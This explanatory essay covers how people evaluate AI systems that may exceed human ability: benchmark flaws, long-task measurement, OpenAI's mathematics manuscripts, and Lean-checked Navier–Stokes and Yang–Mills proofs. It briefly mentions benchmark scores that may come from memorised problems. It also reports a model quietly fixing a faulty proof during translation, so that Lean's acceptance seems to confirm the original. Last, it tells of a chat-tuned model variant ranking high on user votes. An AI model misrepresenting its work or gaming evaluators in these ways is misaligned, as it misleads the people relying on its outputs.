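In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could come from memory. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "flawed" in September.

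METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. This measure had a different weakness, which was a shortage of long tasks. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve has to extend beyond the data, where its shape is partly a guess. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

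Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take a month, or about 160 working hours, would require 24,000 hours, about twelve years of full-time work for one person. Meanwhile, AI companies release new models every few months.

Chollet pointed out that tests written by people can also miss abilities that no human has. Zenil told Nautilus that people mostly recognise their own kind of intelligence. He said they dismissed the intelligence of other animals for a long time, and that insects turn out to be more intelligent the more researchers study them.

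### The 722 manuscripts

Unsolved problems can test abilities beyond those of any human, as long as someone can check the solutions. OpenAI turned to such problems after its models reached the top of its existing mathematics tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. It announced the results on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had produced 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families that might each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

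Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a formal proof and about 216 did not yet have one. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new or needed.

Nobody outside OpenAI had verified most of the other results when the company released them. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. It had consulted a new independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, on how to publish the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group described the collection as including solutions to hundreds of open questions but had not endorsed the findings.

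Mathematicians began to find mistakes almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. These corrections show that experts can find errors, at least simple ones, in work they might not have been able to produce. They don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day.

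Readers also can't work out the model's success rate from the 372 families, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The other problems include ones the model failed to solve and may include ones it solved in a way the company thought too minor to publish.

The number of manuscripts also makes them hard to check. One specialist who spent a week on each of the roughly 216 main results without formal proofs would need more than four years. In practice many specialists would share the work, but they would have to put aside their own research, and the model could produce another collection in the meantime.

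### Navier–Stokes

The same model's best-known claim came a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles it. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that a flow can break down in a finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

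*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean proof with the written one and finds that they don't match, although many readers would assume that the Lean proof confirms the written one. One step in the written proof bounds the size of one function using four more derivatives of a second function than of the first. The corresponding Lean proofs all use five, which gives a weaker result. In another step, about pressure, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

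They give a simple example of how such a mismatch can arise. For x ≥ −1, it is true that:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone can see the error by setting x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 but the faulty version gives −1. Astra produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was right.

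Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also used Astra to look for discrepancies, and they could inspect the lines of code identified in its report. Using one AI system to question the work of another succeeded here because people could check the answers.

They also prove that no computer program could reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that the task is, in a precise sense, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. But these results concern the worst possible cases, and human experts can translate ordinary papers into Lean with effort.

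Hindustan Times reports that Hansen considers the Lean code an accurate solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the code is accurate and the proofs do differ, mathematicians have strong evidence that the theorem is true, but not that the paper they are trying to learn from is correct.

The prize requires more than a certificate. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and then remain accepted by mathematicians for two years before the Clay Mathematics Institute will convene a committee. In September the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. On 4 December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to claims that the problem had been settled, and said the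 institute was following how people's understanding of them developed. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, adds that people had not verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the Riemann proof.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a separate Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. They claim that a flow can break down even with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported the result, and nobody outside their team had reported checking the proof.

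Judges can sometimes do better by ignoring the written paper. In October OpenAI said that its model had solved half of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing the claim. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, but they checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem, and said they were satisfied.

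### Better than us, by how much, and which is best

It is easiest for people to establish that a system is better than they are at a particular task. In chess, losing a run of games to it is enough. In mathematics, a checked proof that generations of experts had failed to find is enough. But the comparison also has to account for resources. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing for Navier–Stokes, so its result is evidence about a large organised effort rather than one mind.

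It is harder to measure how far ahead a system is than to establish that it is ahead, because the measurement requires a scale that continues above the human level. Go has handicap stones, and other games have Elo ratings. Mathematics has no similar scale, because people can't tell from a proof whether they would have taken five years or five hundred to find it without AI.

Experts can sometimes make an informed guess about whether people could have found a result without AI. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, noted that OpenAI's proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint quotes him as believing that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, people could have produced the proof with more effort, so it is little evidence about whether the model can reach ideas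 beyond them. The elementary derivation of the Jacobian counterexample similarly suggests that people could have found it, but in both cases the evidence came after the answer was known.

If two superhuman systems can compete directly, deciding which is better can be easier than measuring how far either exceeds human ability. Suppose that one chess program scores 99% against the best human and another scores 99.9%. A hundred games against that human would hardly separate them, because their expected scores would be 99 and 99.9 points. But by the usual Elo formula, the second program should score about 91% against the first, so a person who knows only the rules of chess could probably identify the better program from a short match between them.

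A mathematics contest could work similarly. OpenAI's model and Claude have each produced a formal proof for a Millennium Prize Problem, but those results don't show which is better, because the problems, computing budgets and amount of human guidance all differed. Organisers could give both systems the same list of unsolved problems, stated in Lean, with the same computing budget, and count the proofs that Lean's kernel accepted.

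Without a contest or a check, people have to choose the answer that seems better to them, and this can mislead them. The website LMArena ranks chatbots by the votes of users, who compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adapted for conversation came second because enough users preferred its chattier answers. The version that Meta released to the public was later ranked 32nd.
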